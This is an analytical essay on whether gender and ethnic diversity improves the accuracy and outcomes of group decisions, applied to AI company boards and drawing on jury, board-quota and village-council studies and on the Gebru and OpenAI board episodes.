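A mixed group may hold a wider range of views than a uniform one without judging more accurately. A judgment is accurate if it is close to the truth, whether or not it is fair or popular. Directors of an AI company need accuracy when they estimate, for example, how often a new model will give dangerous medical advice or how long engineers will take to fix a security flaw. Most research on whether mixed groups judge better comes from outside AI and covers juries, scientific teams and company executives.

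Members of a mixed group may know different things and make different mistakes, and they may prepare and argue more carefully because they expect to disagree. But they may quarrel more and take longer to understand each other, and the majority may ignore what minority members say.

### The effect of correlated errors

Two people have correlated errors if their mistakes tend to occur together, as when two engineers who learned from the same textbook overlook the same fault. The value of a second opinion depends on this correlation.

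Suppose two directors estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth, plus a bias b that both directors share, plus an individual error that averages zero and has variance s² (the average of its square). The correlation r between the individual errors is 1 if they are always identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average of the two estimates contains all of b and half of each individual error. The variance of those two halves together is:

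(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

The expected squared error of the average is therefore:

b² + s²(1 + r) / 2

Suppose directors' estimates share a bias of b = 5, each estimate has a standard deviation of s = 10, and any two estimates have a correlation of r. One director alone has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. Averaging two directors' estimates gives 25 + 90 = 115 if r is 0.8, and 25 + 65 = 90 if r is 0.3. For a group of n people, the second term is s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

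| Correlation r | Two people | Ten people | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 115 | 107 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 62 | 55 |
| 0 | 75 | 35 | 25 |

Two people with fairly independent errors do better than any number of people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. But every figure in the table includes 25 from the shared bias, which does not shrink as more people join. A group can reduce it only if its members' biases differ. If one director's estimates are typically 5 too high and the other's 5 too low, the biases cancel.

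Directors and staff of AI companies may share a bias unrelated to gender or ethnicity. In Pew's surveys, female AI experts were less optimistic about AI than their male colleagues but still much more optimistic than the American public. If the public is closer to the truth, adding female experts to a group of male ones would reduce the bias but leave much of it. If the male experts are right, it would make the group's average view less accurate.

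A second person can also help even if they are less accurate than the first. In the example, someone whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first director's could have a typical error of about 13, instead of 10, and still be a better partner than someone as accurate as the first director whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. An employer who assesses each candidate separately will miss this, because the benefit depends on who is already in the group.

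The formula doesn't show how far a difference in gender or ethnicity lowers r. If two people have the same training and read the same reports, r might fall only from 0.8 to 0.75. That would cut the expected squared error from 115 to 112.5, and the typical error by about 1%. Discussion can raise r again, since people tend to move toward the first number they hear. A board that wants independent estimates should collect them in writing before anyone speaks.

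### Can a diverse group beat the best individuals?

Many judgments involve searching for a good solution rather than estimating a number. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) make a well-known mathematical argument for diversity in such tasks. They simulated simple problem solvers looking for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver checks only the points at certain distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when it finds none. Solvers in a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

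A circle of six points shows why taking turns helps. The points, numbered 0 to 5, have the values 20, 45, 30, 10, 90 and 60. Solver A looks one or two steps ahead for a higher value, and solver B looks three. Starting from point 0, A moves to point 1 and stops at 45, because the next two values are lower. B alone stays at point 0, because the value three steps ahead is 10. But if B takes over from A at point 1, it finds the 90 at point 4, the highest value on the circle.

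In the full simulation, teams of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged about 94.5, compared with 92.6 for teams of the ten solvers that did best alone. The best solvers tended to look ahead by similar numbers of steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports that random groups of 20 and 40 also did better than groups of the best solvers.

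Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which needs these assumptions:

- Solvers never move to a worse solution, and each eventually stops.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution is not the best one, somebody in the population can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average score, with no ties.

The proof then relies on the team being drawn from a very large pool. Such a pool contains many copies of the top-scoring type, so a team chosen by individual score consists entirely of them and gets stuck wherever one of them would alone. A large enough random team almost certainly includes someone who can make each next improvement, and so reaches the best solution.

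In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Thompson called the arguments for this result "fundamentally flawed". Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as printed, in which two solutions have equal values. Thompson argued that the repaired theorem is trivial because it compares copies of one imperfect solver with a group that is assumed to be able to solve the problem. Thompson also attributed the simulation result to randomness rather than diversity, and objected to treating the quantities in the model as human traits.

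Defenders have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Ruling out ties is a small fix, and a simple proof can still be useful if people often forget its conclusion. Groups that modellers choose for variety rather than at random also beat the top scorers, so randomness is not the whole explanation.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on the kind of landscape the solvers search. With random values, a good solution doesn't indicate whether its neighbours are good, so a solver that does best on one circle has little skill that transfers to another. On smoother landscapes, where neighbouring solutions have similar values and expertise helps, teams of the best performers outperform diverse ones under otherwise identical settings. Diverse teams regain the advantage when the solvers have more methods to draw on. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity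 in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that they are inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability.

The theorem therefore shows that choosing a team by individual score can be a mistake, but not how often. It also leaves out most of what makes teamwork hard, because it assumes that the solvers understand each other perfectly, want the same thing and recognise a better solution as soon as they see it. Engineers looking for ways to break a model's safeguards are in a similar position, since they can quickly tell whether an attack works. A board deciding whether to delay a release may not learn for years which option was better, so a member with a good idea has no quick way to prove it.

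### When demographic diversity brings cognitive diversity

The solvers in the model differ in method and have no gender or ethnicity, so the result is about cognitive diversity, meaning variety in knowledge, methods and ways of reasoning. In *Making the Difference*, Page applies the same logic to companies and argues that organisations with diverse employees often perform best, because different tools can achieve more in combination than separately. That conclusion also depends on employees of different genders or ethnicities bringing different tools.

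*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) reviews research on when mixed groups judge better than uniform ones and applies it to teams that build machine-learning systems. Demographic diversity improves judgement only as far as it influences, or goes with, differences in knowledge and skill that matter for the task. A team of men and women with identical training may have little extra cognitive diversity for choosing an optimisation method, but quite a lot for foreseeing how the public will use a product.

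The stage of the work also matters, because before anyone writes code, a team has to decide what a system should predict, who will use the predictions and which parts of a job it should leave to people. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of software that advises students on courses. An experienced counsellor knows that part of the job is to reassure anxious students and draw out interests they haven't considered, which a predicted exam score can't do. Someone who was the first in their family to attend university may know this too, but the counsellor learned it through their profession. A company could therefore add some of the missing knowledge by hiring from other occupations, without changing its gender or ethnic mix.

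People have fewer chances to use such knowledge in later stages. A task with fixed steps leaves little opportunity to apply what they know, so diversity would probably make little difference to it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga use this reasoning to interpret an experiment on engineers' prediction errors, in which programmers worked alone on a problem that the researchers had already defined.

According to standpoint theory, a philosophical account of how social position affects knowledge, members of a marginalised group can understand some institutions better than the people who run them. Group membership only makes this understanding more likely, and members must also engage actively with the issue. A woman from a wealthy family who has spent her career at technology companies may know no more than her male colleagues about how a benefits office treats its clients.

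### Preparing for disagreement

Mixed groups can also do better when their members know the same things. According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, people in a uniform group tend to overestimate how much the others share their information and opinions, so they leave things unsaid. They also feel more pressure to agree, and they check claims less carefully when the speaker resembles them. People who look different from each other expect to think differently, even when they don't, so they are more likely to mention what they know.

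The best-known test of this effect is Sommers's (2006) mock jury study, *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*. Most of the 200 participants were on jury duty in a Michigan county. Sommers assigned them to 29 six-person juries, 14 all white and 15 with four white and two Black members. They watched a 30-minute video of a real trial of a Black man for sexual assault, voted privately and then deliberated for up to an hour. Coders counted how many of 46 case facts each jury raised and how many false statements it made about the case.

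| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.14 | 7.28 |
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |

The difference in the number of facts discussed is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Mixed juries made about 14 errors per 100 facts discussed, compared with about 28 for all-white juries. But mixed juries discussed slightly fewer facts per minute, so part of their advantage came from talking longer.

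White jurors accounted for most of the difference. They raised an average of 5.3 new facts each in mixed juries and 4.3 in all-white ones, and they made 0.7 errors instead of 1.2. Black jurors raised 4.7 facts, which was not significantly different from either group of white jurors. Even before any discussion, 34% of white jurors in mixed juries privately voted guilty, compared with 51% in all-white juries. Information from Black jurors can't explain this, because the white jurors had only seen who else was in the room.

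Sommers suggests that white jurors in mixed groups processed the evidence more thoroughly because they wanted to avoid prejudice, but did not measure their motives. If that is the reason, the effect may be weaker in a committee discussing the cost of computer chips, where nobody is worried about seeming prejudiced. The study had only 29 juries, so its estimates are imprecise, and the gap in facts discussed was only moderately significant (p = 0.04). Coders did not know what Sommers expected to find, but they could see each jury's ethnic mix.

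The study measured the accuracy of the juries' discussions, not their verdicts. Only one jury convicted, 16 acquitted and 12 had not agreed when time ran out, so Sommers could not compare verdicts. A jury that discusses more facts with fewer errors should reach a better verdict on average, but in a real case nobody can check the verdict against a known answer.

### Conflict, slower decisions and tokenism

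The same differences that make people prepare more carefully can also divide them. Psychologists call the sorting of colleagues into "us" and "them" social categorization, and it can cause conflict or lead members to trust only their own side. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found more social categorization in teams with more demographic diversity.

People can also mistake discomfort for poor performance. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite experiments in which mixed groups solved problems more accurately than uniform ones but felt less comfortable and less certain of their answers. A manager who judged teams by how smoothly their meetings went would prefer the less accurate groups. Over several years, the discomfort could also harm a team by leading people to leave or to keep outsiders from joining.

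A group that takes longer to agree has more time to notice a mistake, which is useful when a board is deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. But the delay could do more harm than good during a cyberattack, when engineers have minutes to choose which systems to shut down.

Sommers avoided juries with a single Black member because of the risk of tokenism, which means including someone from a minority without giving them a real chance to be heard. Earlier research had shown that a person with no apparent ally in a group may stay quiet and give in to its pressure, while two people can support each other. The benefits Sommers found may therefore not extend to groups with one minority member.

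AI company boards commonly have only one woman. Women hold 15% of board seats at California's best-funded private AI companies. If companies filled five-seat boards at random at that rate, about seven in ten of those with any women would have only one.

Some researchers conclude that diversity helps only after a minority reaches a "critical mass", which is plausible but weakly supported. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, found 33 English-language reports that had tested whether the effect of diversity changes direction or strength as diversity increases. Only one had used the correct test for a turning point. The theories also contradicted each other, since more than half of the predictions were that moderate diversity is best and about a quarter were that it is worst.

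Even a minority that speaks up may not change the outcome. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* describes a mock-jury study in which deliberating with more diverse peers changed individual jurors' minds, but these changes did not easily carry over into the group's decisions. The researchers were examining transcripts to see whether white jurors spoke earlier or pressed their preferred verdict more often than jurors of colour. If so, a chair could help by asking the quieter members first.

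Colleagues can also undervalue the ideas they do hear. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite an analysis of three decades of American doctoral dissertations that found students from under-represented groups were more likely than others to produce novel work, but their novel contributions were less likely to earn them academic jobs.

### Scientific teams

Scientific teams resemble AI development teams more than juries do. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, analysed 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. They counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together, and as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited papers of its year. They inferred authors' gender from their names.

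Among large teams, 48% of papers by mixed teams were novel, compared with 44% of papers by all-male or all-female teams, and 10.2% had high impact, compared with 8.9%. The paper presents these differences as increases of 9.1% and 14.6%, which are correct as relative changes but look much larger than 4 and 1.3 percentage points.

The analysis accounts for each author's usual performance, so the advantage of mixed teams is not simply due to having more successful members. Yang and colleagues also found that mixed teams had more varied expertise, wider networks of collaborators and more international members. Allowing for these features made the advantage smaller but did not remove it.

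The comparison group is unusual, however. Women are about 42% of the authors in the data, so if gender played no part in forming teams, only about 2% of seven-person teams would be all male or all female. Such teams probably come disproportionately from atypical laboratories, specialties or countries, and statistical controls may not capture all the differences. Yang and colleagues call their study noncausal.

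Novelty and citations also do not measure accuracy, since a paper can be widely cited for a mistaken claim and an unusual combination of sources can be a bad idea. The results are stronger evidence that mixed teams explore more widely than that they are right more often.

### Teams in general

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, who searched in 13 languages and statistically combined 2,638 correlations from 615 earlier reports. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers knew the results. Diversity had a positive but very small correlation with team performance, whichever kind of diversity they looked at.

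| Kind of diversity | Examples | Correlation with performance | Chance that the more diverse of two teams performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Education, values, personality | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Department, years of service | 0.042 | 51.3% |

The last column converts each correlation into a probability, assuming both quantities follow bell curves. These probabilities are predictions, not estimates of the effect of adding diversity, because most of the studies only observed existing teams.

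Results vary widely around these averages. For demographic diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −0.18 and 0.21. The more diverse of two teams would perform better 44% of the time at the low end of that range and 57% at the high end. Directors who have had opposite experiences with mixed teams could therefore both be describing real effects.

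The researchers could only partly explain the variation. The correlation was stronger for research and development teams (0.058) than for other teams (0.020), which is encouraging for AI companies, but differences in department and other job-related traits accounted for most of that gap. The benefit of cognitive and job-related diversity was larger for more complex tasks, but the benefit of demographic diversity was not. The link between diversity and performance was also more positive in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. Wallrich and colleagues take this as a sign that teams should share authority, although a national average is a crude measure of how a particular team shares it.

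The true average correlation for demographic diversity could be even lower than 0.014, because significant negative correlations were missing from the published studies more often than positive ones. The meta-analysis is also better evidence about mixing men and women than about mixing ethnic groups, since 38% of the demographic results concerned gender and only 9% concerned race or ethnicity. The correlation for gender was positive and statistically significant, though tiny, and the one for ethnicity was not significant.

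Yang and colleagues found effects of a similar size, although their findings may seem to contradict these results. If there were as many mixed teams as same-gender ones, the gap in novelty would equal a correlation of about 0.04 and the gap in high-impact papers about 0.02. With millions of papers, these small differences are clearly not due to chance. They could add up to many extra discoveries across a field, but an individual laboratory would find them very hard to notice.

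The results also fit the formula for correlated errors, in which a small change in r produces a small gain in accuracy. Conflict can easily cancel that gain. Sommers found much larger differences, but in an experiment on one kind of task, where every mixed group had two minority members and the subject probably made people careful about prejudice. The experiment suggests what mixed groups can gain under favourable conditions, which most workplaces probably do not offer.

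### McKinsey's claims about profits

Companies often justify diversity programs with four reports from the consulting firm McKinsey, published in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023. All four found that companies with more ethnically diverse executives were more profitable than others in their industry. In the 2020 report, companies in the top quarter for ethnic diversity were 36% more likely to have above-average profits than those in the bottom quarter. According to *Discernment matters even more* (2024), a post on the blog May Contain Lies, the 2023 report claimed "the most compelling business case yet", although critics had already pointed out basic errors in the earlier studies.

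The accounting researchers Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, tried to reproduce the finding with companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Because McKinsey had chosen its own sets of companies, Green and Hand could only imitate its method on a public list. They found that 54.0% of the most diverse quarter of companies outperformed their industry, against 51.2% of the least diverse quarter, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65). They also found no significant relationship between executives' ethnic diversity and sales growth, gross margin, return on assets, return on equity or total shareholder return.

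This does not prove that the true relationship is zero. With about 125 companies in each quarter, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 12 percentage points in either direction. The test would probably have detected a gap as large as McKinsey's (about 16 points in this sample) but could have missed one of 5 points.

McKinsey's method has a more basic problem that a larger sample would not solve. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports Hand's criticism that McKinsey measured profits over several years but executives' diversity only at the end of that period. Diversity in 2020 can't have caused profits in 2016. Green suggests that profits may instead lead to diversity, because profitable companies have more time and money to spend on it.

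In a later project, described in IEDP's *Boardroom Diversity Revisited*, Green, Hand and Sekou Bermiss addressed the timing by using executives' ethnicity at five dates from 2011 to 2021. They compared nine measures of diversity with six of financial performance and again found no reliable link. Similarly, the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.011 between diversity and companies' financial performance, which was not statistically significant.

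Profit is a poor measure of how well a group judges, because it also depends on competitors, interest rates and earlier managers' decisions. It can be misleading for AI governance, since a company that underestimates a model's risks and releases it early may make more money than a rival that judges the risks more accurately, at least until something goes wrong.

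## Do decisions change when different people lead?

Leaders can agree on the facts about an AI system and still disagree about what to do. Two directors might accept the same estimates of how often a new image generator will help forgers and how often it will produce fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, but disagree about which problem the available engineers should work on. More accurate estimates wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the directors weigh the two harms differently.

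Leaders' gender and ethnicity could affect decisions about AI at several points. Someone decides which questions reach a board and which risks staff must test for before a release. A board won't vote on a harm that nobody raises. Leaders also choose other leaders, often from people they already know, and decide whether an employee who objects is a useful critic or an obstacle.

### Resembling people and acting for them

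In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished descriptive representation, in which decision-makers resemble the people they decide for, from substantive representation, in which they act in those people's interests. Pitkin thought resemblance was a poor guide to conduct, since a parliament could mirror the population perfectly and still serve it badly. Voters can hold politicians to account for their actions, but hardly for their personal characteristics.

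Anne Phillips replied in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that this works only if voters can choose programmes that cover their concerns. When politics has long excluded a group, its concerns may not appear in any programme, so its members need to take part in working out the options. Jane Mansbridge (1999) argued that the benefits of descriptive representation outweigh its drawbacks in certain conditions, such as when a group distrusts those in power or when an issue is so new that parties have not taken positions on it. One drawback is that people may watch a leader less closely because the leader looks like them.

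Much of AI governance is new enough to meet Mansbridge's condition. Companies set their first rules on chatbots and synthetic images before most political parties or lobby groups had a view, so the decision-makers' own concerns probably counted for more than they would on a settled subject like income tax. But the theory fits companies poorly in another respect, because women who use a chatbot do not elect the women on its maker's board, and those directors owe their legal duties to the company.

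### Village councils in India

The strongest causal evidence that a leader's gender changes decisions comes from Indian villages. Since the 1990s, India has reserved a third of village council head positions for women. Officials list a district's councils by an old administrative number, reserve every third one, and move along the list at the next election. Because this selection doesn't depend on a council's characteristics, researchers can attribute later differences in spending to the reservation.

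*Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) studied 161 councils in West Bengal and 100 hamlets in Rajasthan. It used villagers' formal requests to the council to measure what women and men wanted. Requests take time and effort, so they are better evidence of what people care about than survey answers. In both states women asked about drinking water more often than men did, as expected where women fetch the water. In West Bengal women also asked for roads more often, partly because roadworks there employ mainly women. In Rajasthan men asked for roads more often, because they travel to find work.

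| Outcome | Head's seat reserved for a woman | Seat not reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Water facilities built or repaired per village, West Bengal | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Water facilities built or repaired per hamlet, Rajasthan | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Roads in good condition, West Bengal | 41% | 23% |
| Roads in good condition, Rajasthan | 90% | 98% |
| Councils with an informal education centre, West Bengal | 67% | 82% |

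The reversal on roads is the most convincing result, because spending followed the local difference between women's and men's requests. If female heads were simply more energetic, or less able to turn down requests, roads should have improved in both states. Irrigation in West Bengal did not follow requests in this way. It made up 20% of men's requests for public works and 4% of women's, yet councils with and without a reserved seat built about the same amount of it.

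The women who won reserved seats were also poorer, less educated and newer to politics than other heads, so one of those traits might have caused the differences. Chattopadhyay and Duflo repeated the comparison in councils where the rules had barred the previous head from standing again, which meant the men were new too. They also repeated it using only seats reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes, where female and male heads had similar wealth. The link between women's requests and spending remained about as strong in both cases.

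Female village heads served women better because they wanted the same things themselves. They were no more responsive than male heads to what the women of their particular village had asked for. Shared preferences would help much less in an AI company if its female executives led very different lives from the women its products affect.

Which seat women hold also matters. In 1993 West Bengal reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women, but only 196 of 3,324 councils chose a woman as head. The head is the only full-time member and holds the effective power. The state began reserving head positions for women in 1998. Under female heads, the share of villages where women had recently made a request rose from 11% to 20%, so a leader's gender can affect who speaks up as well as what gets built. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no such change in Rajasthan.

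Later research found that women in reserved seats often have limited influence. In *Who Actually Governs*, Heinze, Brulé and Chauchard surveyed 320 councils in the state of Maharashtra in 2020 and 2021. They interviewed heads, officials and well-informed villagers, and observed the head, the deputy and the main official discussing a decision. Heads elected to reserved seats scored 10 to 27 percentage points lower than other heads on eight measures of influence. Of those other heads, 22.5% were women.

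This was partly because the women in reserved seats had less experience, less education and fewer contacts. But in the district where the researchers asked about it, 54% of deputies said it was socially acceptable for someone else to do the head's work. About a fifth of deputies and officials said women make worse leaders than men. Heinze and colleagues conclude that such exclusion can break the link between descriptive and substantive representation.

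They measured influence over discussions, though, while Chattopadhyay and Duflo measured what councils built. Both findings fit the model in the 2004 study, in which the policy a council carries out is:

x = αw + (1 − α)m

Here w is the policy the head prefers, m is the policy the local elite wants, and α is the head's influence, from 0 to 1. If a woman replaces a man with the same influence, policy changes by α times the difference between their preferences. The study in Maharashtra suggests that α is often lower for women in reserved seats, and the one in West Bengal and Rajasthan suggests that it is still well above zero. The answer may also depend on the region. In South India, Ban and Rao (2008), in *Tokenism or Agency*, found little evidence either that women in reserved seats were tokens or that they brought policy closer to women's wishes.

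The Indian results apply best to regulators. Like a council head, a consumer agency has a budget and some freedom in using it, such as choosing whether to investigate fake nude images or misleading investment chatbots. The results apply less well to companies. The village women's requests differed from men's because their daily work did, while women and men differ only modestly in what they want from AI. Unlike companies, councils also spend state money and have no competitors.

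### Norway's board quota

Norway's gender quota for boards provides evidence about companies. In December 2005 the government gave public limited companies two years to meet it or face forced liquidation. Boards with ten or more members needed at least 40% of each gender, and similar rules applied to smaller boards. By April 2008 every company had complied.

Researchers disagree about how Norway's board gender quota affected companies' value. Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar reported in 2012 that share prices fell when a minister proposed the law, and that the quota cut the value of companies with all-male boards by about 20% relative to their assets. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, found no significant effect. They point out that the minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, backed a quota in a newspaper on a Friday in February 2002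 and withdrew his support the next day. By their reading, share prices fell after the withdrawal, which would mean investors had welcomed the quota.

Eckbo and colleagues also corrected a statistical error. Because share prices tend to rise and fall together, a law that affects a hundred companies on one day does not provide a hundred independent tests. Once they allowed for this, neither piece of news had a significant effect. The later fall in value was also no longer significant when they left out five large government-controlled firms, which had better access to capital during the financial crisis. Their case is persuasive, although a modest gain or loss could go undetected in a sample this small.

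Matsa and Miller (2012), in *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership*, compared 104 listed Norwegian companies with similar unlisted companies in Norway and with listed and unlisted ones in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. The average number of women on the affected boards rose from 1.1 to 2.3 between 2006 and 2009. Revenues, mergers, joint ventures and costs other than labour changed about as much in the listed Norwegian companies as in the comparison companies.

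However, the chance that a company would cut its workforce by more than 1% in a given year fell by 25 percentage points relative to the comparison companies. The average chance across the sample was 32%. Annual operating profits fell by 4.1% of assets. The effects were strongest in companies that had no women on their boards beforehand. Matsa and Miller suggest that female directors may have cared more about workers' security, or thought that keeping trained staff would benefit the company later.

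The size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is that the quota raised employment by 36%, but methods that give less weight to unusual companies reduce that estimate by up to two-thirds. The years studied include the financial crisis, which could have affected Norway's listed companies differently from the comparison companies. Eckbo and colleagues argue that the fall in profits was probably unrelated to the quota. There is therefore some evidence that the quota reduced layoffs, but only weak evidence that it reduced profits.

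New directors may also affect who gets appointed next. Matsa and Miller found that boards changed strategy partly by choosing executives who thought like them, but there is less evidence that women directors helped other women advance. In *Breaking the Glass Ceiling* (2014), Bertrand, Black and colleagues found that the women who joined Norwegian boards after the quota were better qualified than their female predecessors, and that the pay gap between male and female directors narrowed. They found no robust benefit for other women in the same companies, but NBER's *Corporate Board Quotas and Labor Market Outcomes for Women* notes that the estimates were imprecise, so some benefit remains possible. In Italy, *Female leadership and the gender gap within firms* (2019) similarly concludes that a board quota alone does little to reduce gender gaps lower down in companies.

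An AI company's board is more like a Norwegian company board than a village council, but boards routinely discuss staff cuts and seldom review individual AI models. Norwegian law also required companies to appoint women whether or not the existing directors wanted them, whereas AI companies mostly choose their own directors.

### Studies of boards and AI

A few recent studies look at board diversity and AI, mostly by counting words in annual reports. Elsayed and Ahmed (2025), in *Board of directors' attributes and artificial intelligence disclosure*, counted AI-related terms in the reports of Egyptian banks from 2018 to 2022. Banks with larger or more gender-diverse boards used more of these terms. The study's random-effects regression assumes that lasting, unmeasured differences between banks are unrelated to who sits on the board. This might not hold if, for example, foreign-owned banks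 have both more women directors and more to write about AI.

Gouiaa and Huang (2024), in *How do corporate governance, artificial intelligence, and innovation interact*, used a similar word count for just over 50 NASDAQ-listed companies. Board diversity was significantly correlated with AI development and innovation, but the strength of the link varied by industry and by how they measured innovation. They also tested many relationships on a small sample, which makes it more likely that some appeared by chance.

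Both studies measure how much companies write about AI, which is a poor guide to how well they govern it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 British annual reports. In 2025, 41% of reports mentioned a risk from AI, but only 4.3% gave specifics such as a mechanism, a control or a target. Just seven of the 9,821 reports described harm from AI. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that 48% of the US companies it examined cited AI when describing their board's oversight of risk, which a company can do by adding one sentence.

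Other studies use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Chouchane studied 245 listed Saudi companies from 2015 to 2022 and found that AI adoption and women on the board were each associated with higher ESG scores, and that the two together had an additional positive effect. Chouchane used each company's earlier figures to reduce the risk that the link arose because good scores attracted women directors. But rating agencies commonly give points for having women on the board, so part of the link may come from how the scores are calculated. *Board Gender Diversity and Innovation Strategies* (Feyisetan and Alkaraan, 2026) found a positive link between women directors and ESG scores among Britain's FTSE 350 companies, but it was too weak to matter much economically.

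Differences between industries can create a link between women directors and responsible AI teams even if directors' gender has no effect. According to Thomson Reuters, financial, communications and information technology companies are more likely to have these teams than energy and materials companies. Suppose that 80% of companies in the first group and 20% in the second have one. If 60 of 100 companies with many women directors are in the first group, compared with 40 of 100 companies with few, then 56% of the companies with many women directors and 44% of those with few will have a team, a 12-point gap caused only by industry.

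Researchers can adjust for industry, but not for everything that leads a company to change its board and its AI policy at the same time. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* reports that the share of boards with an AI expert rose from 15% to 25% over the period it studied. A company that replaces several directors to bring in such expertise may well also recruit more women. Its AI oversight would then improve because of the added expertise, which a study of gender would not account for.

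Outside AI, studies of corporate disclosure disagree on how many women directors make a difference. Al-Okaily and Naueihed, in *Boardroom balance*, found that British companies disclosed more about preventing corruption as women's share of the board rose, but less once it passed 22%. *Examining Airlines' Environmental and Social Disclosure* (2025) found that airlines' reporting improved meaningfully only with at least four women directors. On a ten-member board that would be 40%, above the level at which the British companies began to disclose less.

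The studies of AI also focus on gender, or combine it with traits such as age and nationality, so they cannot be used to predict what would change with more Black, Hispanic or Asian directors.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist born in Ethiopia, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell until December 2020. She had written a paper with Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the biases they learn from web text, and readers' tendency to assume that fluent output reflects understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

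Gebru asked who had objected and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet a list of conditions. Gebru also wrote to an internal women's group, criticising the company's diversity efforts and advising colleagues to stop spending time on them. Google cited that message in its reply and said it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says this was a dismissal.

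Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the paper had arrived a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers at short notice and did not normally check how well they covered earlier research. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the affair had raised among staff but did not say the company had been wrong about the paper.

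Gebru's case is good evidence that employees can find it hard to publish criticism of their company's main technology, but much weaker evidence that her gender or ethnicity decided the outcome. Google had a commercial interest in language models, which would have made the paper unwelcome from anyone, and Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review of papers on sensitive topics that year. A white man who set the same conditions might also have lost his job, or managers might have negotiated with him. Outsiders have no comparable case to check.

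Later events don't settle the matter either. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a Black woman and a senior engineer, in charge of its work on responsible AI. A day after announcing this, it dismissed Mitchell, a white woman, saying she had broken its rules by moving files outside the company. Croak's appointment maintained the team's descriptive representation by keeping a Black woman in a senior role, but it did not restore the independence to criticise that Gebru's supporters wanted.

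### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In November 2023, two of the six members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were women. They and two of the men, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, many of them probably for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, making the board all male.

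Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes, and that he had tried to push her off the board over a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required his removal.

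*OpenAI's Lack of Gender Diversity on its Corporate Board*, an opinion piece in Visible Magazine, argues that the loss of both women from the board made unethical conduct more likely. It relies on its writers' own comparison of 140 companies that US authorities had pursued for bribing foreign officials with 140 that they had not. Companies with more women in leadership were less likely to have been pursued. But this is another correlation across companies, and it covers only bribery that investigators caught. Bribery is also a known offence, whereas the directors of an AI company may disagree in good faith about when a model is safe.

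The votes at OpenAI did not divide by gender. Two men and two women removed Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, signed the letter demanding his return. The all-male board could also have come about by chance. If the settlement had kept one of the four directors at random and added two recruits from a pool with 30% women, the board would have been all male about one time in four (50% × 49%). Toner was also in open conflict with Altman, while D'Angelo helped negotiate the settlement, so there were reasons other than gender for her to leave and him to stay.

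Gender may still have played a role. People who need a new director within days tend to call someone they know, which favours men in an industry where most senior people are men. OpenAI added three women in March 2024, when it had more time to search.

### Incentives and shared background

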